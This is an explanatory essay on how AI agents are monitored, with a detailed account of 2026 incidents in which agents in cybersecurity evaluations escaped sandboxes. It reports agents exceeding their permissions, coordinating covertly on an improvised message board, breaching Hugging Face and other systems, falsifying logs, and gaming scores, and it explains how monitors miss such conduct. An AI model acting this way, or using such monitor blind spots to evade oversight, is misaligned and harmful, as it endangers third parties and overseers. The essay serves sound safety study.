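# Where Monitors of AI Agents Look and What They Miss

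## What monitors do and why people cannot examine everything

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task through a series of actions, such as running commands or editing files. Agent developers, and some of the firms that use agents, record these actions and search the records for harmful or unauthorised behaviour. As in fraud detection at a bank, software scans most of the records and people read a tiny part of them, so detection depends heavily on which part people see.

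Agents fail in mundane ways as well as alarming ones. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines an incident as any event in which the use of an agent directly or indirectly causes harm. In one of its examples, an agent with remote access to a user's computer altered the system until the computer was unusable.

### A coding agent and its record

Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent to "clean up old branches" (side copies of a project's code). The agent lists the branches on the shared server, writes a pattern that matches the old-looking ones, and issues a command to delete them. The programmer may have meant only the copies on their own laptop. This case comes from *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the checks that the AI developer Anthropic built into its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent went further than the request allowed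 while doing the task, and nothing in the case suggests sabotage.

All of this leaves a record of the request, the model's written reasoning, each command and its output. The full record of one agent's work on one task is called a run (researchers also say "trajectory" or "transcript"). A monitor is a rule, a classifier or another AI model that checks runs and flags some of them. A simple rule might flag every command that deletes a branch on a shared server, while a model can compare the command with what the programmer asked for.

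Two monitors on the same run may receive different material. Ezell and colleagues describe an evaluation in which an agent's written reasoning revealed its plan to cheat by skipping the tests its code had to pass. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code would not receive that reasoning. It receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands, because Anthropic worried that the agent's own prose could persuade the classifier to make a bad decision.

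A monitor needs a control protocol, a set of rules that determine which actions of a possibly untrustworthy agent are checked, who or what checks them, and what happens next. Claude Code's "auto mode" works roughly this way. File reads, searches and edits inside the project folder go ahead unchecked, since the programmer can review the edits later through version control. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier before they run. A quick first pass gives a yes-or-no result and errs toward blocking, and only the actions it flags get a second, slower check. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another route. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and refers the matter to a person.

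The older arrangement was to ask the user about each command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of those prompts. Most of the commands were presumably fine, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence that users were careless. An accompanying experiment provides better evidence. In sessions with 1,053 paid testers, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary prompt. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. They were working in a made-up environment and had no code of their own to lose, so a careful engineer may well refuse more often than they did, but those conditions less easily explain the decline over a session.

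### Five places to lose a bad action

Now take away the blocking classifier. The agent's commands simply go into a log, and a monitor scans the log. For someone to stop the branch deletion, five things have to happen. A monitor has to read the run and then flag it. A person has to open the alert, judge it correctly, and act before the damage is done. The chance of stopping a bad action is the product of five probabilities, each conditional on the stages before it:

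$$P(\text{stopped}) = P(\text{read}) \times P(\text{flagged} \mid \text{read}) \times P(\text{opened} \mid \text{flagged}) \times P(\text{judged right} \mid \text{opened}) \times P(\text{in time} \mid \text{judged right})$$

With some invented but not unreasonable numbers:

| Stage | Chance, given the stages before | Left out of 100 bad actions |
|---|---|---|
| A monitor reads the run | 0.9 | 90 |
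| The monitor flags it | 0.8 | 72 |
| A person opens the alert | 0.7 | 50 |
| The person judges it correctly | 0.9 | 45 |
| The person acts in time | 0.9 | 41 |

Although no single stage looks bad, 59 of the 100 get through. A perfect monitor in the second row would raise the result only from 0.41 to 0.51. A ten-point improvement helps most at the weakest stage. Raising 0.7 to 0.8 gives 0.47, while raising the first 0.9 to 1.0 gives 0.45.

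A monitor's chance of catching an incident is the chance that it examines the relevant transcript times the chance that it recognizes the incident there. The result can't be higher than either factor, so it is zero if the monitor never examines the transcript. When Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts in 2026 for cases where its models had reached real outside systems, the search left out a set of transcripts that should have been included. That set contained one more incident, which better judgement about the scanned transcripts would not have caught.

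The first two stages have standard measures. Coverage is the share of runs that at least one monitor reads. It can be used to estimate the first probability only if bad runs are no likelier than others to go unread, which is sometimes a poor assumption. Recall is the share of bad runs that a monitor flags, out of those it reads. A monitor can reach perfect recall by flagging everything, so one also has to consider its false positive rate, which is the share of harmless runs it flags.

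Anthropic's figures for auto mode show the trade, though they count single commands rather than whole runs. The quick first pass alone wrongly stopped 8.5% of harmless commands and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. With the slower second check added, the false positive rate dropped to 0.4% and the misses rose to 17%, which is a recall of 83%. (The dangerous commands in that test were 52 real cases of an agent overstepping, so the 17% is a rough figure.)

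Precision is the share of flagged runs that are bad. It depends on both the monitor and the base rate, which is the share of all runs that are bad. When bad runs are very rare, even a good monitor can produce mostly false alerts.

Much less is known about the human stages. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes measuring "end-to-end detection" by planting flaws in agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the people. Outside testers have already done this to monitors, but Pistillo and colleagues found no comparable public test of the human reviewers who come after them. So anyone filling in the table for a real company has some evidence for the second row and has to guess at most of the rest.

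### Before, during and after

A check's timing determines what harm it can still prevent. A check before the action can prevent the harm entirely, because a blocked deletion never runs. It usually needs no person, so the five stages reduce to two: the command has to reach the classifier, and the classifier has to block it. But these checks slow the agent down and sometimes block harmless commands. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, a run with 250 checked commands would have one wrongful refusal on average, which is tolerable if the agent just tries another way but maddening if the refusal ends the session.

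A monitor that reads during the run is too late to stop the command that set off the alarm, but it can still prevent what the agent would have done next, so speed matters. Pistillo and colleagues divide the delay into the time from action to flag, from flag to review, and from review to remedy. They illustrate these stages with a case that OpenAI disclosed. The monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking three minutes later, but the run did not end until 2.5 hours after that.

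Reading after the run can only help with repair and prevention. Someone can restore the branch from a backup, cancel a leaked password, warn the people affected, or change the rules for next time, but nobody can unsend an email. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) says later review is not enough for actions such as emails to third parties, financial transactions and changes to live databases if the remaining risk is unacceptable. It proposes a confirmation step before such actions. To avoid a bottleneck, the software would hold only the risky action while the agent continues with steps that do not depend on it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that asking permission after an irreversible step only notifies the person and gives them no control.

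One advantage of late reading is that the monitor can use the whole run. A command that looks routine at minute five may look different next to what the agent did at minute fifty. Developers therefore tend to mix the three, in unequal amounts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a new classifier for test environments that blocks an escape attempt before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person. For most of its evaluations, the company had previously run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts after the runs ended.

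### Failures that nobody listed

An anticipated failure is of a kind that someone has told the monitor or reviewer to look for. Auto mode ships with more than twenty block rules, including rules against mass deletion, sending internal data outside, switching off logs, and pushing changes straight into a live product. Anthropic tuned the classifier to catch overreach and honest mistakes because it had specific examples of both.

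An unanticipated failure is harmful or unauthorised behaviour of a kind that nobody had told the monitor or reviewer to look for. No list can eliminate these failures. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) explains that agents are meant to work across many settings without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can write down in advance every sequence of actions they might take or every way they might fail. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic noticed that a model in training had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, including on tasks that had never mentioned a reviewer. Probably no checklist included this behaviour.

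People did spot it, though, and the company undid three days of training, so problems that nobody anticipated can still be detected. A monitor with broad instructions may also catch things that no specific rule describes. For example, auto mode's classifier treats whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised unless the user asked for it, which could cover many actions that nobody anticipated.

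The usual numbers would not show that a monitor was missing unexpected failures. In the table, the monitor's recall is 0.8. Suppose that 90 of the 100 bad actions are of familiar kinds, for which recall is 0.88, and ten are of unfamiliar kinds, for which it is 0.08. The average is still 0.8, but if the other four stages are unchanged, the chance of stopping a failure is about 45% for a familiar kind and 4% for an unfamiliar one.

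Real test sets can be worse than this because they may not contain the unfamiliar failures at all. Anthropic's 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or it was flagged afterwards, so the set could not include failures that went unnoticed.

### Spending a review budget

People can't read everything that AI agents produce. Pistillo and colleagues work through one extreme example, OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and produced text that would take one person roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read full-time.

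People also cannot read every transcript from everyday use. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. Reading 50 million transcripts at one minute each would take more than 20,000 people working forty-hour weeks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action in long chains, and recommends combining approval at set points, live monitoring, review in batches, and AI-assisted oversight.

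The review budget is the number of runs or alerts that people can read in a given time. At Anthropic it is about 50 transcripts a week. The third row of the table should not be filled in as 50 in 100,000, because automated filtering and summarising come before human review, and a good filter would put the worst cases at the top. It is unclear how good the filter is, and Anthropic has said that it did not test the summarising and human review steps extensively.

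*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a review policy stated as a percentage means little without the number of cases people would have to read. At this scale, sending the most suspicious 1% of transcripts to human reviewers means they must read half a million or more a week.

Sending more alerts to a human reviewer does not always improve safety. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that refers five actions a day to its reviewer with one that refers five hundred. The second can do worse because by the three-hundredth approval the reviewer is tired and in the habit of clicking yes. This result comes from a model of reviewer fatigue, not a study of real reviewers, but it is consistent with the decline Anthropic measured in its testers.

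There are three main ways to use the limited time for review. In targeted review, people read the runs that a score or rule ranks as most suspicious. If the ranking is good, this finds far more bad runs per hour of reading than the other two methods, but runs with unremarkable scores go unread.

A random audit selects runs by chance, and every run has a known, nonzero probability of being selected. Auditors don't need to know in advance what a bad run looks like, so the sample is as likely to include an unfamiliar kind of failure as an equally common familiar one. But random audits are wasteful when bad runs are rare, because fifty random transcripts will most likely contain none.

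The remaining method is to have cheap software read everything and people read a few runs at the end. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes such a system. It begins with activation probes, which are small detectors that work on a model's internal signals, and continues with an AI reviewer, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation before people respond. This greatly increases coverage. But people still see only the runs that earlier layers scored as suspicious, so human review is still targeted, although the runs are now selected after software has read all of them. OpenAI also audits its current internal traffic.

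People mostly read runs that some score has selected, and they build and test those scores largely on failures they already know about. Their scrutiny therefore probably concentrates on the failures they expect. It is much harder to find out whether this happens and what goes unread as a result, because the evidence would have to come from runs that nobody had a reason to open.

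## Which agent runs are monitored at all

Some of that evidence appeared in the summer of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests, and both companies reviewed large numbers of runs that nobody had examined closely. Their published accounts show at which of the five stages each warning failed.

The tests were cybersecurity evaluations, in which a developer has a model attack a practice target to measure its hacking ability. Developers often switch off some of the usual safeguards for these tests, because they learn little about that ability if the model refuses to hack. Protection then depends on the sandbox, an isolated computing environment that should keep the agent away from other people's systems.

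### OpenAI and the Hugging Face breach

By mid-2026 OpenAI had monitors that read its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these monitors covered many of the training runs for its most advanced models and "a significant majority" of internal coding-agent use. They did not run on the evaluations that led to the breach.

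The first of the five probabilities was therefore zero for those monitors. But a separate cybersecurity tool monitored the research environment for suspicious activity, and staff sometimes noticed things themselves. OpenAI received its first warning about six weeks before the breach.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents in training runs that were supposed to work separately began leaving notes for one another in May, on an internal server meant to supply them with software. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board, as well as instances of forbidden internet access.

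On 27 June the cybersecurity tool flagged a scan of the research network. Responders traced it to an evaluation called ExploitGym and recognised that agents were using the server as a message board and as a way to move through the network. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. The activity continued for another week, until its volume knocked the server out late on 4 July.

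While investigating the outage, responders found signs of an administrator-level takeover. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the routes they had identified and brought a rebuilt server online. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents again had internet access, along with a new message board.

Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data had been affected. The alert that exposed the agents came on 19 July, and OpenAI began shutting down the evaluation that day. It found evidence linking its agents to the breach on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July.

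| Date in 2026 | What happened | Stage that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees the message board and forbidden internet access | Judging correctly, or acting in time |
| 27 June | A tool flags a network scan; responders find the cause and let the evaluation continue | Judging correctly |
| 4–5 July | An outage leads responders to the takeover; they repair the server and evaluations resume | Judging correctly, in part |
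| 8–18 July | Agents break into Hugging Face; no monitor reads their reasoning, and OpenAI lists no alert | Reading and flagging |
| 19 July | An alert leads to an investigation and a shutdown | Acting in time |

The decision of 27 June is the clearest error of judgement, because the responders had most of the facts. They knew which evaluation was responsible and roughly what its agents were doing. OpenAI's report gives no reason for their advice, but one can guess at it. Agents in a hacking test are meant to scan and probe, so a scan may have looked like the test going well. (Anthropic has had a milder version of this problem, with reviewers dismissing correct flags on faulty training environments.)

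The late-May sighting is harder to assign to one of the five stages, because the team had looked and had seen the message board. The responders saw it too, in June. Yet OpenAI writes that in early July the board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders" in charge of detection and response. The five stages treat the reviewer as one person who both understands a warning and can stop the run. In a large company these may be different people, and one has to pass the warning to the other.

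OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in its blog post that they "should have". *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects to "could have". "Should have" fits the events of 27 June better.

Luck also played a large part in the discovery. The outage happened because the agents overloaded a server, which a quieter group would not have done. The 19 July alert was about activity inside OpenAI's own systems that played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. If the agents had left those systems alone, OpenAI might have had to wait to hear from Hugging Face, whose investigation had already found the name of OpenAI's server.

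Even the successful alert was slow to take effect. It arrived at 12:03 UTC, six days too late for Hugging Face, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

It is less clear what went wrong in training, where the message board began. OpenAI's monitors covered many training runs, but the company has not said whether they covered the runs involved. If they did, the monitors read the agents' notes and raised no alarm that anyone acted on, which would be a failure to flag rather than a gap in coverage. When OpenAI later reviewed one training run that contributed to the main model involved, it did find that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply as training went on.

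### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to examine its own cybersecurity evaluations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began the review on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. They involved six of 141,006 runs. The earliest dated from April, so the evidence had been in the company's records for up to three months before anyone searched for it.

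The models could reach the internet without breaking out of their test environments, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the environments connected. Irregular builds evaluations for Anthropic and ran the environments. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access. Neither company knew about the mistake, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions either.

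Nearly everything in these incidents went wrong at the first stage. There was no alert for a reviewer to misjudge. Anthropic's after-the-fact reviews mostly covered only a sample of evaluation runs. If that sample had been a random 10% of runs, it would have had a 90% chance of missing any given incident confined to one run, however good the reviewer.

Reading the runs afterwards would also have been too late to prevent some of the harm. In one of the incidents, a malicious file that the model published stayed online for about an hour, and 15 outside systems ran it in that time.

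The first search missed some runs because of how Anthropic chose the 141,006 it covered. These were runs in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, and it relied on an AI agent to find them quickly in a huge archive. Anthropic explains in its later assessment that staff found the missing set in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. That set included the fourth incident, the oldest of the four, which dated from January and had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

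Choosing the runs this way is somewhat circular. The incidents happened because people were wrong about which tests could reach the internet, and the search began from a list of tests that people thought could reach it. That list may well omit the tests that people wrongly thought were offline.

Anthropic's second search relied much less on such beliefs. It covered roughly 481 million transcripts, including those from evaluations unrelated to hacking, from training environments, and from agents that work for other agents. A first pass kept the 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Anthropic's model Claude then reviewed these and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

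This is much better evidence than the first search provided, though it can't rule out a fifth incident. About 472 million transcripts got only the first, cruder pass. Finding the four known incidents again is a weak test of the search, partly because Anthropic designed it after studying them. Even if the four had been a random sample of all such incidents, a search that catches only half of such incidents would find all four one time in sixteen. The search also looked for internet access, so it could easily have missed an agent that did damage inside Anthropic's own systems without going online.

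### Why the evaluations went unread

Neither company overlooked monitoring in general. Both had put it where they expected harm. A rough way to express the value of monitoring a run is

$$\text{value} \approx P(\text{agent misbehaves}) \times \text{harm if nobody intervenes} \times P(\text{monitor leads to a stop})$$

A coding agent with access to a company's real software can do serious damage, so the middle term is large. In a sealed test, the middle term is close to zero, and so is the whole product. Anthropic's July account describes this reasoning. A test range with only fictional scenarios "may appear to be low-risk" because nothing inside it is real. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before the breach.

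The reasoning is sound as long as the seal holds, but no one could be certain enough that it would. Suppose an agent is ten times as likely to do something forbidden in a hacking test as in ordinary coding, that it would do similar damage if it got out, and that the seal fails in one test out of a hundred. The expected harm from a test is then a tenth of that from a coding run. That would justify monitoring tests less, but not leaving them unmonitored.

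The factor of ten is invented, but there are reasons to think that hacking tests bring out bad behaviour. In its August account of new security measures, Anthropic points out that these tests reward persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and that companies run them many thousands of times. Some of the tasks may also be impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

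Seals can also fail on many runs at once. Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared an internal server, so a weakness in it exposed all of them. Anthropic's four incidents all came from evaluations that one partner had built. An average failure rate of one in a hundred could mean a long period without failures, followed by thousands of exposed runs at once.

The most serious problem was that both safeguards depended on the belief that the sandbox would hold. A company would normally want a monitor that works when the sandbox fails. If a sandbox fails in one test out of 100 and a monitor independently stops 80% of the resulting trouble, trouble gets through in one test out of 500. But if the company has no monitor because it trusts the sandbox, trouble gets through in one test out of 100. Anthropic concluded that it had depended mostly on one safeguard, which was setting up the test environment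 correctly.

Monitoring hacking tests also posed practical problems. Safeguards that block actions would spoil the test, and although a monitor that only reads would not, existing monitors were badly suited to the job. When Anthropic ran its cybersecurity classifiers over the transcripts of three of the incidents, they triggered on the opening instructions, before the model had done anything. A monitor like this flags every hacking test, so it can't distinguish the one that has reached a real company. To be useful, it needs information about which targets belong to the exercise.

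The companies had some reason not to monitor everything. Live monitoring uses computing power and needs staff on call, and watching a test that really is sealed takes time away from watching agents with real access. But the resources needed to read transcripts can't fully explain the lack of monitoring. Anthropic found the fourth incident in August and had published the results of its search of 481 million transcripts by 9 September. A slow scan of the evaluations that used few resources had been possible all along.

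### Testing OpenAI's claim about its current monitor

OpenAI claims that if the wider chain-of-thought monitoring it had deployed by late August had been running in July, it would have caught the early activity and paged the security team "more than a day" before the agents breached Hugging Face.

Such a monitor would plausibly have flagged something, because the agents acted conspicuously. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimated that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. (Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.) More than fifty agents had joined the board within hours of the first message. Agents that joined the attack recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside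 their task and unethical.

The timing is not demanding either. The new message board appeared on the afternoon of 8 July, about two and a half days before the first exposure of Hugging Face's internal data early on 11 July. A monitor could have missed everything on the first day and still caught the activity "more than a day" before the exposure, the margin OpenAI gives.

The number of agents helps as well. Suppose that a poor monitor flags only one misbehaving agent in ten. With fifty agents, the chance that it flags at least one is

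$$1 - 0.9^{50} \approx 0.995$$

This assumes the monitor's misses are independent, which is too optimistic because agents that reason alike tend to go undetected for the same reason. Even so, a monitor has many more chances to catch something with fifty agents than with one.

While reviewing the runs, OpenAI "specifically improved" its monitor's recall for the kinds of behaviour in the incident, using the hindsight of its investigation. A monitor tuned on an incident will naturally do well when tested on that incident. OpenAI does not say how much of this tuning went into the deployed version, or how the version it had in July would have performed on the same runs. We would need the July version's result to judge whether coverage alone was the problem.

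OpenAI also doesn't give a false positive rate with the claim, so a reader can't tell whether the monitor would have paged someone about nearly every ExploitGym run.

The claim covers the first two stages, up to the point where someone is paged, but not how people respond. On 27 June an alert did reach people, who investigated it, understood much of what they saw and let the evaluation continue. They might have responded better to a page on 9 July, particularly so soon after the outage, but rerunning a monitor can't show whether they would have.

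No outsider has published confirmation of the claim. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking it was outside the scope of their investigation. They found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated had small parts falsified by agents, whereas OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read.

A fairer test would run the pre-incident version of the monitor on the July evaluations mixed with ordinary ones, and measure both the number of false alarms and the time to the first true alarm. Anthropic came closer to this, though without the ordinary runs. It ran an existing offline monitor, which reads transcripts after the fact and looks mainly for sabotage, on three of its incidents.

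The monitor flagged about half of Claude Opus 4.7's actions during its attack. It would also have flagged the incident involving an unreleased research model, but probably only because that model wrote that it had caused harm. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, involving Claude Mythos 5, the monitor flagged about 1% of actions and would likely have missed it.

Mythos 5 had written repeatedly that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the share of flagged actions rose to about 50%. Removing the research model's reasoning had the opposite effect, and the monitor flagged nothing. Anthropic's auto-mode classifier, which also doesn't see the reasoning, would have denied 66% of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident and 55% in the Opus 4.7 incident, but only 7% in the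 research model's incident, perhaps because that run looked so much like a normal exercise.

Anthropic's new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents, but Anthropic built them after the incidents, so this result benefits from hindsight, as OpenAI's does. The older offline monitor is a better guide to what wider coverage would have achieved at the time. It would probably have exposed two of the three incidents but missed the most worrying one.

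### What the companies now require

Since the breach, OpenAI has required chain-of-thought monitoring for all tool-using training and evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. For its more capable Astra class, it requires monitoring for every use with tools. The company says it aims to extend monitoring to all workloads where any model has tools.

OpenAI has also changed how it responds to flagged activity. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the responders can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule directly addresses the failure of 27 June, when responders who understood what the agents were doing could decide that it didn't require a stop. They would now need positive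 evidence that the alert was wrong. OpenAI is also working on infrastructure that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds to a page.

Anthropic's rules depend more on the setting. It has a real-time classifier for its test environments and now has a similar one for its higher-risk training environments. At the end of August, some of those training environments were still paused, awaiting manual review. Offline monitoring covers nearly all of the company's internal use of agents. The company has added another offline classifier, instructed to look for incidents like the four Anthropic found, and is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

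Anthropic has drawn up a set of practices for outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards, and has asked them all to commit to it. Under these practices, testers should continuously monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, using a monitor that knows the scope of the exercise. If a run goes outside that scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise. Testers should also check that the sandbox is sealed before every evaluation. The practices address the gap Anthropic considered its largest, but Anthropic has to rely on its partners to carry them out.

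These rules cover most of the runs that caused trouble in 2026. They still allocate monitoring by expected risk, but with a much higher estimate of the risk from evaluations. OpenAI's threshold, for instance, depends on a model's capability, which developers run evaluations partly to measure. A new model that is more capable than expected could therefore fall below the threshold during its first tests, unless OpenAI classifies untested models cautiously.

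Any rule about "all" runs also requires a complete list of runs, which Anthropic's first search lacked. A company can wrongly report full coverage in good faith if the runs its monitor missed are also missing from its count. To catch this error, the company can compare the monitor's records with an independent tally, such as the bills for computing time, or let an outsider count the runs.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) gives an early outside estimate of the share of agent activity that could be monitored in OpenAI's system before the new rules. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports that estimate as 99.2% for the coding tool Codex and roughly 75% to 94% for another internal channel.

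In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an assessment of Anthropic's August risk report. The reviewers had only that report to work from. A separate agreement, which Anthropic announced in September, gives METR access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the four incidents, which METR could use to check whether Anthropic's list of runs is complete.

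## Detectors for known failures and searches for unknown ones

Even a monitor that reads every run needs someone to give it a way to tell bad runs from good ones. Written rules, classifiers trained on examples people have labelled good or bad, and AI models prompted with a description of bad behaviour all start from failures someone had already thought of.

### Rules, labelled examples and prompts

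A rule detects only the behavior its author specified. For example, a rule that flags branch deletions on a shared server will catch every such deletion but miss an agent that keeps the branches and overwrites their contents.

Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, tested rules and AI monitors on the same invented bookkeeping task, in which an agent had to check four customer orders against delivery records. The agent could see its score, which was the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete, and could inflate it by dropping unfinished orders from the list or by marking orders complete without doing the work. Two rules, one for each trick, caught all 14 episodes in which an agent tried either trick, and they wrongly flagged only 1 of 35 honest failures, a result that no single AI monitor matched.

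Kezendirane then scripted a trick that the rules did not cover. An agent that has finished two of the four orders scores 2/4, or 50%. If it adds two orders that nobody asked about and completes them, its score rises to 4/6, or 67%, with no further progress on the job. Neither rule flagged any of these episodes.

The more capable AI monitor in the study, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, missed them too. One version of its prompt defined manipulation as any action that raises the score without real progress, and gave the two known tricks only as examples. Padding the list clearly meets this definition. Gemini flagged none of the first 5 episodes, and none of 25 more in a repeat that Kezendirane had registered in advance. Its descriptions were mostly accurate, and 82 of its 100 explanations in the repeat mentioned the extra orders, but it classed the episodes as unfinished work.

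A smaller monitor, Llama 3.1 8B, did better. In one set-up it flagged all 25 padded episodes and none of 25 honest look-alikes, but every explanation gave the same false reason, that the agent had removed required orders. Such an alarm could still be useful, but a reviewer who checked the stated reason would find it false and might well dismiss the alert.

This small study used one toy task and one scripted version of the new trick, and Gemini ran with minimal thinking. A stronger model with more time to reason might have made the connection.

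A classifier's training examples serve as its list of known attacks. Researchers can test how well it detects other attacks by leaving a whole family out of the training data and testing on that family. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, did this with 4,047 recorded agent sessions covering 12 kinds of attack in seven families. Their detectors generalised to families absent from training. The detectors used counts, such as how many different files and network addresses a session touched, and not the names of files and programs. That probably helped, because even an unfamiliar way of stealing data involves reading the data and sending it somewhere.

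*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines detectors of agents that have begun to follow an attacker's instructions. The detectors performed almost as well on new tasks as on familiar ones, but their ranking reversed when the agent used tools that were missing from the labelled data. A developer who had chosen the best detector on familiar tools would therefore have chosen the wrong one for unfamiliar tools. The alert thresholds set in training also failed. Randomly hiding tool information during training mostly restored the ranking, but the thresholds failed even in tests where tool information was not the problem. Developers often give agents new tools, so a detector may encounter unfamiliar tools more often than new kinds of attack.

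*StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for catching rogue agents early, provides more encouraging evidence on prompts. Removing every example of one category of bad behaviour from an AI judge's prompt lowered the judge's early-detection score by only 0.02 on average. In a roughly comparable test, the score for a set of fixed rules fell by 0.07, and by 0.14 for attacks through the software supply chain.

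The loss of 0.02 is compatible with Gemini's 0 out of 25 because the two tests withheld different things. Supply-chain attacks are a standard topic in computer security, and a large model has probably read about them in training even if its prompt contains no example. Nobody had written about padding the order list in Kezendirane's invented scoring system. Taking examples out of a prompt mostly tests whether the model can do without a reminder, which is easier than recognising a failure that nobody has described.

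### Signatures and anomalies

Computer security has had this problem for decades. An intrusion detection system searches the activity on a network or computer for signs of an attack. Signature detection compares that activity with descriptions of known attacks. Anomaly detection builds a statistical model of normal activity and flags departures from it, so in principle it can catch an attack that nobody has described. For the branch-deleting agent, a signature might be the deletion command itself, while an anomaly detector might flag the agent for deleting forty branches when it normally deletes one or two a week.

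Commercial products for protecting individual computers nevertheless depend largely on written rules. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024) measured how much of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that real attackers have used, those rules cover. The version they studied had 191 techniques, such as stealing stored passwords or deleting logs. The products Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic had rules for 55%, 52% and 48% of them. Splunk and Elastic also give their rules risk scores, and their high-scoring rules, which analysts are more likely to act on, covered only 25% and 26% of the techniques.

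None of the three products covered 53 of the techniques. If their gaps had been independent of one another, the expected number would have been much lower:

$$191 \times 0.45 \times 0.48 \times 0.52 \approx 21$$

The gaps overlap partly because some techniques are hard for any such product to detect. For 21 of the 53, Virkud and colleagues concluded that the suggested detection methods were ineffective, often because they would produce too many false alarms. Other techniques happen where the product has no access, as when an attacker studies a company's social media pages. These are decent reasons to leave a technique out, but they apply to every vendor, so a second product adds less coverage than you would expect from the percentages. Similarly, two AI monitors that read the same transcripts and were built by people who studied the same incidents may well miss the same things.

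The percentages also overstate how much the products can detect. A single rule is enough to count a technique as covered, even though attackers may have many ways of carrying it out. Carbon Black had 142 rules for one technique, while roughly one technique in ten had only one rule. MITRE adds a technique to the catalogue only after people have repeatedly verified it in real attacks, so a product that covered the whole catalogue could still miss new techniques. A risk-assessment company told Virkud and colleagues that its customers nevertheless tended to read 90% coverage as "90% secure".

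Anomaly detection should have filled this gap, but few organisations used it despite years of research. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson tried to explain why in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). They argued that machine learning is good at finding things similar to what it has seen, whereas finding a new attack requires recognising something different. A detector trained only on normal activity needs a complete picture of what is normal, and real network traffic is too varied to provide one. New software, misconfigured machines and sudden bursts of visitors all produce unusual traffic, and nearly all of it is harmless.

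Mistakes also do more harm in attack detection than in product recommendation, where a shop that suggests the wrong book loses almost nothing. A false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a missed attack can be ruinous. Even a correct alert shows only that something is unusual, and the analyst still has to work out what it means. Sommer and Paxson called this the semantic gap. They advised keeping the scope narrow, with a particular kind of attack in mind. That probably improves the detector, but it gives up much of the hope of finding attacks that nobody listed.

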